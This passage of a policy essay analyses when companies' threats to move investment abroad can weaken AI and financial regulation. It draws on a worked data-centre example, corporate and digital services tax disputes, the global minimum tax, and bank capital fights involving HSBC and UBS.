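In this made-up example, a data centre costs its owner 1,000 a year at home, 600 for the building and equipment and 400 for running it. The next-best site abroad would cost 1,040. The company needs the capacity, so it will run the data centre somewhere.

| Stage | Yearly cost of staying | Yearly cost of going abroad | The company leaves if the rule costs more than |
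|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 1,000 + the rule | 1,040 | 40 |
| After building, nothing can move | 400 + the rule | 1,040 | 640 |
| After building, chips worth 360 can move | 400 + the rule | 680 | 280 |

Before the data centre is built, home is only 40 a year cheaper than abroad, so a rule that costs 41 a year sends the project abroad. Once it is built, the company must pay 600 a year for it whether it stays or goes, so that sum no longer affects the choice. Staying costs another 400 plus the cost of the rule, while leaving costs 1,040 for a whole new data centre, so the company will tolerate a rule costing up to 640. If it can take chips worth 360 a year with it, the new site costs that much less, and the limit falls to 280. How much of a real AI data centre can be moved is an empirical question, and the power the host gains depends heavily on the answer.

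A company that plans a second campus can threaten to build it elsewhere, even after the first is running. A rule costing 50 a year at each campus would leave the existing one running but send the next one abroad. This is why Eden and colleagues say that a steady stream of new investment can stop a bargain from obsolescing.

The 40 matters only for rules that the company can escape by building elsewhere, such as a limit on the campus's water use. Moving would not free it from a duty to test every model sold to Australians, because that duty applies whether the model runs in Queensland or Oregon, and building at home would still be 40 cheaper. To carry out a threat over the testing duty, the company would have to pay 40 more each year just to punish the government. It might do that to deter other countries from copying the rule, but a threat that costs the company money is harder to believe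 than one that saves it money. The company could also stop selling in Australia, but then it would lose its revenue there as well.

### Do investors fear rules, or changes to them?

The government gains power over the company once the data centre is built, and a company that expects this may also build elsewhere because of it. Suppose the country has no rule, but the company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that, once it has built, the government will impose a rule costing 500 a year. The company would stay and pay, since leaving would cost it 640 a year. The expected cost of the rule is therefore 50 a year, more than the 40 the company saves by building at home, so it builds abroad. The country would get the data centre if it had a rule costing 30 a year that nobody expected to change.

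The World Bank makes the same argument about real companies. It points out that they routinely invest in heavily regulated places, so what they fear is "sudden rule changes". When companies cannot predict how a government will use its powers, they demand higher returns, commit for shorter periods or stay away. This inference is plausible, but the World Bank does not support it with a survey of investors or a comparison of countries. Przeworski and Wallerstein's result points to the same conclusion, but it comes from a model of taxation.

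Public finance theory explains why a government's promise not to change the rules is hard to believe. *Vanishing Tax on Capital Income in the Open Economy* describes the return on existing capital as a pure rent, meaning income the owner would go on earning even if the state taxed it. Taxing that return away entirely is therefore efficient, while taxing new capital slows growth. A government that followed this reasoning every year would always tax new capital lightly and existing capital heavily, and investors can predict this.

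Some governments try to reassure investors with very long commitments. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators, which the World Bank cites as an example of the public money that countries put into competing for this investment. Safety rules are hard to fix for 20 years because a regulator in 2026 can't know what tests the models of 2030 will need. A law that allows the regulator to add tests later gives investors the open-ended risk they dislike. A government can reduce that risk, but not remove it, by publishing the procedure for adding a test, with notice periods and a limit on costs.

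Companies that want no rule at all can also say that they want certainty. A government can test this claim by offering a fixed, modest rule with a long timetable. A company that still objects is objecting to the rule itself rather than to uncertainty.

### The government's gamble

In the same example, the minister weighs a proposed safety rule that would benefit the country by 100 a year against the risk of losing an unbuilt data centre that would be worth 300 a year. If officials think the chance of losing the project is *p*, the expected loss is 300 × *p* a year. They drop the rule when this exceeds 100, which happens when *p* is more than one in three.

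Suppose the rule would cost the company only 15 a year. The project is 40 cheaper at home, so the true chance of losing it is zero, but officials don't know the size of that gap. If they think it could be anything from 0 to 40, with every value equally likely, the chance that it is less than 15 is 15/40, or 37.5%, and they drop the rule. If they think it could be anything from 0 to 80, the chance is about 19%, and they keep the rule. The officials reason correctly in both cases, and the true gap lies within both ranges.

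The company knows its own costs, and it benefits from making the gap sound small. If one meeting persuades officials to give way, the company saves 15 a year. A company whose gap really was 5 would give the same warning truthfully, so officials can't tell an honest company from a bluffer by what it says. They can learn more from actions that would be expensive for a bluffer, such as paying for a grid connection in another country, though companies also keep spare sites for ordinary commercial reasons. If the government passes the rule and the company builds anyway, officials will give its next warning less weight, but a government that always gives way never learns which warnings were bluffs.

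The World Bank notes that governments may rely on the companies they regulate to explain the technology, so officials may not know what a rule will cost. Suppose a company would leave only if a rule cost it more than 40. If it says the rule will cost 60 when it will cost 15, even officials who know that limit will expect it to leave. Fairfield argued that a mistaken belief like this is enough for the threat to work.

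Governments seem to make concessions to business when investment is weak. *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank 1992) covers 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and finds that low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate tax burdens, especially during economic crises. That fits the theory, but governments that cut taxes in every slump as routine stimulus would produce a similar pattern.

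### What makes a threat credible

Officials can check several conditions that make a threat more or less believable:

- Rival sites. The closer the next-best site is in cost, the smaller the rule that will drive a project away. Governments narrow the gap themselves when they bid against each other for a plant, in contests known as locational tournaments. They can also widen it. In the invented example, a faster grid connection worth 20 a year would raise the gap from 40 to 60, and a rule costing 50 would no longer matter. Hirschman describes Ireland doing something similar about a different kind of exit. Alarmed by mass emigration in the 1950s, it adopted a national plan in 1958 to make staying more attractive, although he left open whether the plan or a weaker British economy caused emigration to fall.

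- Sunk cost. Companies' warnings don't always specify whether they mean a working data centre or the next one. Officials need to ask, and to find out how much of the equipment could leave.

- The size of the local market. Mexico could bargain hard with carmakers at entry because they wanted its customers. This helps only if a company has to build in the country in order to sell there. An AI developer usually doesn't, unless buyers such as hospitals or defence agencies insist on local processing.

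- Regulatory certainty. A warning is more believable where companies can't tell what the government will do next, since they may leave because of rules that don't yet exist. It is less believable when the rule is cheap, published and stable.

- Many investors reacting together. In the example, losing the project costs the country 300 a year. If there is a 60% chance that another company would take over the site and its power supply with a similar project, the expected loss falls to 120, and officials should keep the rule unless they think the chance of departure is above 83%. If the departure would take a second project of the same size with it, the loss is 600 and the threshold falls to one in six. Block's investors all respond to the same loss of confidence. The handful of companies that build AI data centres are also competitors for land, chips and electricity, so one company's withdrawal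 may frighten the others or leave more room for them.

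## What does competition over corporate tax show?

Corporate tax is the best-documented case of governments competing for mobile capital. Governments publish their rates, companies report where they earn their profits, and economists have spent decades measuring what happens when a rate changes. Corporate tax is also the subject of a recent dispute between American technology companies, two mid-sized democracies and the US government.

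### Why each government holds back

George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski set out the standard model in their 1986 article *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*. In the model, many small regions tax capital to pay for public services. Capital moves freely between regions, but residents and land stay put. The total amount of capital is fixed, so capital that leaves one region goes to another.

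Owners of capital will not accept less after tax than they could earn elsewhere. When one region raises its tax, some of them leave, until those who stay are again earning the going rate. The residents therefore bear the tax, through lower wages and rents. They lose the full amount of the increase but get less than that back in services, because the region now has less capital to tax. The region does best to stop raising the tax when the last pound of public services is worth this many pounds to its residents:

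1 / (1 − ε)

Here ε is the percentage of its capital that a region loses when it raises its tax rate by 1% of the current level. If a region raises the rate from 20% to 22%, a 10% increase, and loses 2% of its capital, ε is 0.2. Revenue then grows by about 8% instead of 10%, and the last pound spent on services has to be worth £1.25 to residents. The region will not pay for a service worth £1.10 per pound, although its residents would have wanted it if the capital had stayed.

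If the regions are identical, they all hold the tax down equally, and none of them gains any capital. They could all raise it together without losing capital. No capital moves, and nobody threatens to move it. This is a pure case of anticipatory restraint, which can cost regions revenue even when no investor leaves.

The model assumes that governments want what their residents want. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan instead assumed that governments take as much revenue as they can get, in which case competition protects taxpayers.

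### How much investment responds?

Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen put the results of 25 studies on a common scale in *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment* (2003). A typical estimate was that cutting the host country's tax rate by one percentage point raises foreign direct investment (money companies put into businesses they control abroad) by 3.3%. The estimates ranged from several times that figure to no effect, and a few showed investment falling. Lars Feld and Jost Heckemeyer pooled 45 studies in 2011 and found a median of about 2.5%.

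These responses are substantial, but a tax cut can still lose revenue. A government that cuts its rate from 25% to 24% gives up 4% of its revenue on existing profits. Even if all taxable profits then grew by 3.3%, it would collect slightly less than before. If only foreign investors responded, and they earned a quarter of those profits, it would lose about 3% of its revenue. This helps explain why governments that believe capital is mobile stop cutting their rates well short of zero.

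The estimates also mix different kinds of investment. Foreign direct investment includes the purchase of an existing company and loans to a subsidiary, neither of which necessarily adds buildings or jobs. De Mooij and Ederveen found that the type of data was one of the main reasons studies disagreed.

### Moving the profits without the factory

A company can also respond to a tax by changing its accounts, without moving any workers or machines. Suppose it earns 100 a year in a country that taxes profits at 25%, so it owes 25. It transfers its brand to a subsidiary in a country with a 10% rate, and the subsidiary charges it a royalty of 60 a year for using the brand. The company now pays 10 on the 40 left at home and 6 on the 60 abroad, which saves it 9 a year.

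*The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, estimates that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. The estimate is based on comparing profits with wages. In low-tax countries, foreign-owned firms made roughly ten times as much profit per dollar of wages as local firms, while in high-tax countries they made less than local firms. If the companies had moved real operations, the wages would have moved too. The 36% figure depends on the assumption that foreign and local firms would otherwise be equally profitable. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson have argued that some other estimates of profit shifting, based on American data, count the same income twice.

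Even owners of assets that cannot move find ways to reduce their tax. The *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, describes profitable North Sea oil companies merging with firms that have unused tax losses. The OBR expects the completed mergers to cost the government a net £1.3 billion by 2031-32. The same forecast shows that investors sold assets before the Autumn Budget of 2024 because they expected capital gains tax to rise, which brought forward an estimated £5.8 billion in tax bills. About three-quarters of that came from sales they would otherwise have made later in the same year.

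A company that threatens to move if a tax rises may be able to move only its reported profits. That would reduce government revenue, but profit shifting is weak evidence that a car plant or a data centre would close, so it should not convince a minister that jobs are at risk.

### Did rates fall to the bottom?

The worldwide average statutory corporate tax rate fell from about 40% in 1980 to between 23% and 24% in the mid-2020s, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group. Britain's rate fell from 52% at the start of the 1980s to 19% in 2017.

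Corporate tax revenue rose even as rates fell, from a little over 2% of GDP in the average rich country in 1980 to more than 3% in recent years. Governments removed deductions while they cut rates, more businesses became companies, and profits grew. Governments might have collected still more without competition. A change in economic opinion may also explain some of the rate cuts, since many governments that cut corporate tax in the 1980s were cutting income tax too.

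Britain then reversed course, raising its main rate from 19% to 25% in April 2023. The OBR attributes the growth in corporate tax receipts as a share of GDP to that increase and to resilient profits. It estimates receipts at 3.1% of GDP in 2025-26 and expects them to reach 3.6% by 2031-32. But from the same month as the increase, companies could also deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately. The combination resembles the tax on uninvested profits in Wallerstein and Przeworski's model, because it falls lightly on new investment and heavily on the profits of past investment. Britain's experience therefore shows that a country can raise its rate without losing revenue, but it doesn't show that investors ignore tax.

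Larger countries tend to have higher corporate tax rates. Australia has charged its big companies 30% since 2001, while Ireland, with about a fifth of the population, used a 12.5% rate to attract foreign companies. Sam Bucovetsky explained the pattern in a 1991 model of two countries of unequal size. When a big country raises its tax, so much capital moves abroad that returns fall everywhere, which makes leaving less attractive. A small country's tax has no such effect, and foreign capital is large compared with its own economy, so it gains more by undercutting. Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman added another reason in 2004. Companies that benefit from being near suppliers, skilled workers and each other will accept higher taxes to stay, so a government can tax an industrial cluster more heavily than an isolated plant. Size does not fully protect a country from tax competition, and the United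 States cut its federal rate from 35% to 21% in 2018.

### A tax on users

Governments introduced digital services taxes because companies can operate in one country and book their profits in another. The British government's *Digital services tax review report* explains that, under the usual international rules, a country can generally tax a foreign company's profits only if they relate to physical activity inside its borders. A search engine can earn large sums from British users with little physical presence in Britain. A digital services tax instead takes a share of the revenue from local users, whatever profit the company reports.

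Britain introduced its digital services tax in 2020. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026) describes a 2% charge on revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. It applies to companies with more than £500 million in worldwide turnover and at least £25 million from British users. Receipts rose by 17% in 2025-26.

A company cannot reduce this bill by moving an office or a server. It could avoid the bill only by giving up its British users, and the largest companies did not do that. They passed on the cost instead, which worked better for them than leaving would have. Google added a 2% charge to advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers.

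Canada enacted a 3% digital services tax in June 2024, backdated to 2022, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Google began charging Canadian advertisers a 2.5% surcharge in October 2024, before the government had collected anything. On 27 June 2025, President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

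### Whose threat was it?

In Canada's case, the force came from home-state pressure, meaning tariffs, trade threats or export controls that a company's own government uses against a country that regulates the company. The companies had opposed the tax for years, and Canada had passed it anyway. In the last days before the first payment, Washington's position changed, while the companies' plans for investment in Canada, as far as anyone knows, did not. The threat also fell on different people, because an exit threat puts a company's own project at stake, while a tariff hurts Canadian exporters of cars, steel or lumber over a dispute about search engines. In June 2026, British business groups warned that Britain's own tariff dispute with Washington could cost manufacturers billions (Koopman, 2026, *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*).

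Britain's decision to keep its tax supports this reading. Both governments wanted technology investment, and Britain had more private AI investment to lose, so if fear of upsetting the companies had decided the matter, Britain should have been at least as likely to give way. The countries differed more in their reliance on trade with the United States, which takes about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports and roughly a sixth of Britain's. But a comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and the taxes were also at different stages. Britain had been collecting its tax for five years, whereas companies were about to receive their first bill for Canada's, covering several years at once. As Przeworski and Wallerstein's model would suggest, a tax that is about to start may be harder to defend than one already in force.

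American technology firms and their trade associations had asked Washington for years to act against these taxes. Home-state pressure on Canada can therefore begin with companies using instrumental power in Washington. This fits Hirschman's expectation that owners of capital would rely on political influence in the largest countries. A Canadian lobbying register would not record this lobbying. Canada could reduce the pressure by finding other customers for its exports, but not by finding other investors for its data centres.

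The two kinds of pressure sometimes merge. In September 2025 Britain and the United States announced a technology pact that its backers described as a £31 billion vote of confidence in British AI. Washington suspended it that December, weeks after Britain's finance minister, Rachel Reeves, confirmed its digital tax in her Budget. According to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*, the Americans were frustrated by Britain's refusal to give ground on trade barriers more broadly, so the tax was only part of the dispute. Washington used the prospect of technology investment as its own bargaining tool. A British official worried about losing AI projects would have had as much reason to worry about Washington's decision as about any company's.

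### Where the two taxes stand

In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax, singling out European nations (South China Morning Post, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax*, 2026). The threat came a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with Washington (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026), and Brussels refused to back down. But in August, after the administration insisted that the tariff was "not a bluff", Britain signalled that it might reconsider its tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026).

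The British digital services tax was still in place in late September, when campaigners wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their letter, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), urged him to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. Abolition is not among the main tax changes that the OBR lists from the October Budget. The government has always called the tax temporary. It intends to replace the tax with an international agreement on where large companies pay tax, but has pushed back its target date from 2024 to 2027, as Bloomberg Tax's *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid OECD Delays* (2025) reports.

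Canada gained little by dropping the tax. In July 2026 the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the administration would give Canada no credit for its concessions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada's concessions have meant little to Trump administration* (2026). Talks collapsed again in August. Trump then put 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian exports, accusing Canada of discriminating against American carmakers, dairy farmers and drinks companies. Collins (2026) recounts in *Culture change* that the Bloc Québécois leader, Yves-François Blanchet, called on the prime minister, Mark Carney, to bring the tax back. Carney refused in September. By December the two countries were negotiating again, and Percival, in *Canada Expects Trump to Lift Sweeping Tariffs Under Trade Deal*, quotes Carney saying he would expect any agreement to remove the tariffs.

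It is unclear whether Carney refuses to revive the tax because he fears it would wreck the negotiations or because he is glad to be rid of it. Either way, giving up the tax did not protect Canada from tariffs over cars and milk. A government that gets what it asked for can bring up its next complaint, whereas a company usually has reason to go ahead with its project.

### Closing the exit by agreement

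The global minimum tax is an attempt to solve the problem in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, where every region would gain if all of them raised their taxes together. In October 2021 about 140 countries agreed through the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, that multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% wherever they book their profits. If a country taxes those profits at less than 15%, it can collect the difference itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

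In the earlier example, the company paid 10% on the 60 it had moved abroad. A top-up to 15% adds 3 to its bill, so the saving from the royalty falls from 9 to 6. The agreement makes shifting less profitable but does not end it, because 15% is still well below 25%. Countries can also still compete for real investment, because the rules will eventually exempt yearly profit equal to 5% of payroll plus 5% of the value of buildings and equipment, with more generous allowances until 2033. A data centre with £1 billion of buildings and equipment could therefore earn about £50 million a year free of the top-up.

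South Korea passed the global minimum tax into law in 2022, and Britain did so in 2023. The United States then objected to other countries topping up the taxes of American companies. In 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it judged unfair. On 28 June the G7 agreed to exempt groups with an American parent company from other countries' top-up taxes, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider group of countries that had negotiated the minimum tax adopted the exemption in January 2026.

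American companies still owe any top-up tax that a host country charges on profits made there. They also face the United States' own minimum tax on foreign profits, but that tax pools profits and taxes from all foreign countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another. Britain could collect much of the tax that a British group saved through India's tax holiday for foreign cloud providers. Under the exemption, an American group would keep more of that saving if India charged no top-up of its own. The companies building most of the AI data centres have thus recovered part of the exit option that the agreement was meant to remove.

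The agreement remains in force in weakened form. The OBR still includes the top-up taxes in its forecast, and the law firm Travers Smith notes that Britain has kept amending its law to match the OECD's guidance. In November 2026, Baker still thought it worth asking the head of tax policy at KPMG's British firm whether the system had survived the American carve-out (Baker, 2026, *KPMG's Tim Sarson on the UK Budget, pillar two, and taxing billionaires*).

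### From tax rates to testing duties

Estimates of how investment responds to tax do not apply to a safety rule. A profits tax takes a share of what a company earns in a country each year, whereas a duty to test a model costs roughly the same whether the model earns £5 million or £500 million. If Britain extended its digital services tax to AI, a developer earning £500 million a year from British users would pay £10 million a year. Testing two models at £2 million each would cost it £4 million.

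Delay could reverse that comparison. If a new model would add £20 million a month in British revenue, a test that delayed its launch by a month would cost the developer twice as much as the tax. A government that wants to keep its rule cheap should therefore worry more about the waiting time than the fee, for instance by letting companies launch if the regulator misses a deadline. The developer's cheapest response would probably be to launch later in Britain than elsewhere, just as companies found it easier to shift profits than factories. British users would lose some access, but no data centre would have to close.

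The model of tax competition applies to rules about data centres, which a company can escape by building elsewhere. It hardly applies to a requirement to test AI models, which, like the digital services tax, depends on where the customers are. Pressure from a company's home government carries over most easily, because a tariff does not have to match the cost of the rule that provoked it. A testing requirement that cost an American developer almost nothing could still lead to a tariff on British cars. City AM's *Big Tech pays up as Reeves keeps digital tax* reports that Trump already objects to foreign laws and regulations as well as taxes, saying they are "designed to harm, or discriminate against, American technology".

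## What do disputes over bank regulation show?

A tax raises money every year, but a bank safety rule benefits the public only in a crisis. The main type of bank safety rule is a capital requirement, which makes a bank fund part of its lending with shareholders' money (capital) instead of debt. Suppose a bank has £100 of loans, funded by £3 of capital and £97 of debt. If £4 of the loans go bad, it can't repay everything it owes. With £10 of capital, the shareholders would absorb the loss and the bank would survive. The bank bears the cost of the rule every year while the public may never notice the benefit, and most AI safety rules share this problem. Large banks have also threatened to leave countries over safety rules, and the outcomes of some of those disputes are now known.

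### Which banks could refuse a rescue?

In October 2008, weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the American and British governments wanted to put public money into all their largest banks, including the healthy ones. If only weak banks take the money, accepting it shows that they are weak, and the state ends up owning part of only the worst banks. Healthy banks wanted the government to guarantee their debts but didn't want it as a shareholder.

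Hank Paulson, the American treasury secretary, got the nine largest banks to accept $125 billion and dismissed none of their chief executives, which is partly why many people remember the rescue as a gift to Wall Street. Britain put $111 billion into two banks, Royal Bank of Scotland and the merged Lloyds and HBOS, and removed their chief executives. HSBC refused to take part.

Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural power and bank bailouts*, interviewed senior officials and compared the banks' finances to separate structural from instrumental power in the two rescues. American banks had the stronger lobby, and phone logs and memoirs show that they had much more frequent access to top Treasury officials. Paulson had run Goldman Sachs. If lobbying and connections had decided the terms, the healthy American banks should have done better than HSBC, but they did worse.

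The banks differed in where they did their business:

| Healthy bank | Dependence on the home market | Response to the government's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | 95% of loans to American borrowers | Objected, then accepted |
| JPMorgan | 75% of business in the United States | Reluctant, then accepted |
| HSBC | About 20% of profits from Britain | Refused |
| Deutsche Bank | 27% of income from Germany | Refused |

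When the chief executive of Wells Fargo asked why he was in a meeting about bailing out other banks, Paulson pointed to the officials beside him and said, "Your regulator is sitting right there." He added that the regulator would call the next day to tell the bank it was short of capital. Wells Fargo had almost no business outside the United States, so it couldn't ignore the threat. HSBC told British officials that it would take them to court if they tried to force it to take part. It also sent the head of its British business, rather than the group's chief executive, to meetings with the chancellor.

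HSBC could resist British regulators without leaving Britain because it had what Culpepper and Reinke call an outside option, meaning enough income elsewhere to withstand whatever those regulators might do to it. In a summary of the research, Culpepper argues that HSBC was powerful because Britain mattered little to it, not because it dominated the British economy. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan mattered enormously to the American economy, but they gave way because they depended too much on the United States to risk a quarrel with its regulators.

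The difference cost British taxpayers money. The American government took warrants, which gave it the right to buy bank shares later at the depressed price of September 2008. The warrants from the nine banks earned more than $4 billion, including $3 billion from Wells Fargo, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, which hadn't needed capital. By 2014, Culpepper put the American gain on the bank investments at $8–10 billion and the British loss at about $14 billion.

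HSBC may instead have turned down state capital because it was expensive, since Britain asked for a 12% dividend and the United States only 5%. Culpepper and Reinke answer that the American warrants made the overall price similar, and that Barclays rejected state capital and then paid even more for private money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. This is persuasive for Barclays, which cared more about independence than price, but nobody knows what HSBC would have done at 5%. A minister also told Culpepper and Reinke that the British government had no legal power to buy into a healthy bank against its will. They reply that banks can sue in the United States too, and that a bank sues only if it can do without its regulator's goodwill.

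The French and German cases help answer another objection, that a few big banks can resist more easily than many banks can. French banking is as concentrated as British banking, yet the French government put capital into all its major banks. German banking is much less concentrated, but Deutsche Bank still wrecked the collective plan. The pattern holds in four countries, though the evidence comes from a handful of healthy banks in a single month.

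Woll (2016) also doubts that lobbying explains the rescues but draws a different conclusion, that finance is strongest when banks collectively do nothing, because the state then has to stabilise the economy alone. The two accounts are compatible, since a British plan to share the cost needed HSBC to take part, and HSBC could defeat it just by staying out.

### Why did Britain tighten its rules anyway?

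In 2010, after the financial crisis, an international bank lobby group claimed that raising capital levels by two percentage points would cut output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1% and destroy nine million jobs. Many politicians believed something similar. George Osborne, who became Britain's chancellor that year, warned against the "stability of the graveyard".

British regulators tightened bank capital rules even though banking had not become much less important to the economy. Bell and Hindmoor (2017), in *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK*, report that the Bank of England told banks in March 2013 to find another £27 billion of capital. Banks' highest-quality capital rose from 7% of their risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets, counted according to how risky they are) at the end of 2011 to more than 11% by 2015. Finance and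 related services still employed 7% of the workforce, and most business investment still relied on bank loans, so a theory based only on the size of the industry would have predicted that regulators would remain cautious about tightening the rules.

Bell and Hindmoor's explanation starts with what officials believed. Banks described capital as money they had to set aside, leaving less to lend. From 2011, Bank of England officials publicly disputed this. Capital is a source of funds, like deposits or bonds, so a bank that sells £1 billion of new shares has £1 billion more to lend. The banks also said shareholders' money costs more than debt. Officials replied that debt was cheap partly because lenders expected the state to rescue a big bank, and that shareholders demanded high returns partly because banks had so little capital that small losses could wipe them out. In their submissions from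 2012 on, the banks stopped claiming that higher capital would reduce lending.

The government had also moved responsibility for financial stability to a new committee inside the Bank of England, which could set requirements without consulting the banks and whose decisions ministers could not veto. The Bank's staff grew from 1,900 in 2009 to 3,600 in 2014, partly because it took over bank supervision, and the larger staff could check the industry's forecasts instead of relying on them. The committee's members don't stand for election, so they have less reason to fear a slump than the officials Lindblom described.

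Public anger also helped. In 2012 the Libor scandal, in which bankers had rigged a benchmark interest rate, undid the industry's efforts to restore its reputation. Bell and Hindmoor concede that the effect of this anger is hard to separate from that of new ideas and institutions.

### HSBC reconsiders London

In April 2015, two weeks before a general election, HSBC announced that it was reviewing whether to keep its headquarters in London. Hong Kong was the obvious alternative. HSBC's main complaint was the bank levy, a tax on banks' balance sheets that the chancellor, George Osborne, had raised repeatedly. A bank with its headquarters in Britain paid the levy on its worldwide business, so HSBC could escape much of the cost by moving.

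In July Osborne announced that he would cut the levy's rate in stages and, from 2021, charge it only on banks' British operations. He made up the revenue with an 8% surcharge on banks' profits in Britain. HSBC would have owed the surcharge wherever it had its headquarters. Smaller British lenders that had paid little or no levy, and could not move abroad, would also owe it. In February 2016 HSBC's board voted unanimously to keep its headquarters in Britain.

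Osborne made his concession on the charge that HSBC could avoid by leaving, but he kept ring-fencing, which since 2019 has required large banks to hold ordinary British customers' deposits in a subsidiary separate from their investment banking. Moving its headquarters would not have exempted HSBC from ring-fencing, because the rule applies to British deposits. This is what we would expect if companies' threats to leave work only against rules they can escape by leaving.

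Capital requirements fit this pattern less well. HSBC could have escaped Britain's group-wide rules by moving its headquarters, yet Bell and Hindmoor found that the country's comparatively strict capital rules remained in place. One difference is that the Bank of England set the capital rules, while a chancellor who had to answer for growth and jobs set the levy. The stakes were also different, since cutting the levy lost the Treasury some revenue, but weaker capital rules could have left it paying for another bank rescue.

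But the levy change is ambiguous evidence of structural power. Osborne wanted to end what he called bank-bashing, and he also forced out the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator the industry disliked, so he may have been responding to lobbying or acting on his own preferences. We also don't know whether the concession kept HSBC in London, because Chinese share prices crashed during the review and Hong Kong looked riskier.

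### A floor under the competition

Banks compete across borders, so a government that raises capital requirements alone may see its banks lose business to foreign rivals. To try to limit this problem, the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, agrees on minimum standards that each country then writes into its own law. It finished its first agreement, Basel I, in 1988 to keep countries from undercutting one another's standards. Like the global minimum tax, shared minimum standards reduce the gain from moving business to another country.

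But the Basel I minimum had loopholes. It measured capital against risk-weighted assets, and a mortgage counted for half its value, so a £100 mortgage needed £4 of capital while a £100 business loan needed £8. Basel I also let banks count some kinds of debt as capital. British banks' capital fell from an average of 5.5% of their total assets in the late 1970s to 2.5% on the eve of the 2008 crisis, when two Basel agreements were in place.

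Basel III, drafted in 2010, raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, with a further buffer of 2.5%. Heavy lobbying helped delay full implementation until 2019. When the European Union turned the agreement into law, France and Germany pushed for a maximum as well as a minimum, which would have stopped Britain from setting higher requirements than its neighbours. Britain rejected a compromise in May 2012 and eventually won the right to exceed the minimum. An international agreement can therefore protect a strict regulator or restrain it, depending on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum.

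An international standard also weakens if the largest market doesn't adopt it. In January 2025 British regulators postponed the last part of Basel III by a year, to January 2027, because they didn't know when the United States would adopt it.

### Switzerland and UBS

The current test is Switzerland, where Credit Suisse, the second-largest bank, collapsed in March 2023. The government arranged for UBS, the largest, to take it over with state support, which left the country with one global bank whose assets are nearly twice the size of the economy.

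The government blamed part of the failure on Credit Suisse's foreign subsidiaries. The parent bank had funded them partly with debt, so when their value fell, the parent's own capital fell too. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Implementation of too-big-to-fail measures* (2026), UBS's capital covers about 45% of the value of its foreign subsidiaries, so a $10 billion loss on them would reduce the parent's capital by $5.5 billion. With 100% cover, the loss would not reduce the parent's capital, and the bank could sell subsidiaries in a crisis without weakening itself.

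UBS called the plan "extreme". In March 2025, Reuters' *UBS could relocate Swiss HQ if capital demand is not reduced* relayed a report that the bank was exploring a move. That November, Bloomberg's *UBS Chair Spoke to Bessent Over Possible US Move, FT Reports* (2025) relayed another report, that UBS's chairman, Colm Kelleher, had discussed a move with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and had found the administration "receptive". Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and UBS kept saying publicly that it wanted to stay. An executive at Cevian, a Swedish investment firm and UBS shareholder, was blunter, describing the government's message as "UBS is too big for Switzerland", according to FStech's *UBS faces pressure to consider leaving Switzerland as capital reforms spark debate*.

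A move by UBS would at least have made sense, because the rule applies to Swiss parent banks and a parent in New York would escape it. Two experts commissioned by the finance department estimated the yearly cost of an extra $10 billion of capital, one at $320 million and the other at $560 million. UBS estimates that the current version of the rule would require an extra $16 billion, which at those rates would cost between $510 million and $900 million a year. Its net profit in 2024 was $5.1 billion. In New York, however, UBS would face American rules, which include stress tests. London would not help much either, because the department points out that Britain already has a similar rule for parent companies.

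The government kept 100% cover in the bill it sent to parliament in April 2026 but softened the accompanying regulations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) explains that ministers relaxed the treatment of software and dropped, for now, stricter rules on deferred tax assets, after most respondents to a consultation objected. The estimated increase in UBS's requirement fell from $26 billion to $20 billion, partly because of these changes and partly because the bank's foreign subsidiaries had shrunk.

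In August a committee of the upper house weakened the bill (Kleinschmidt, *Bundesrats-Plan «zu hart»*, 2026). UBS's chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, said he could tolerate a compromise that let the bank meet part of the requirement with AT1 bonds, which lose their value or turn into shares when a bank is in deep trouble (Swissinfo, *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote*, 2026). The finance department had already rejected this idea because Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds had absorbed losses too late. On 23 September the full upper house overruled its committee and voted 29 to 16 for 90% cover in the highest-quality capital (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026).

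The lower house's committee chose the same figure in November, by 13 votes to 12, after rejecting 100% by 17 to 7. Colliander (2026), in *Bakslag för UBS*, reports that a large minority wanted 80% and that the full chamber is due to vote in December. If the chamber picks another figure, the bill goes back to the upper house and the decision is delayed until 2027. The Social Democrats have hinted that they could demand a referendum if parliament softens the rules.

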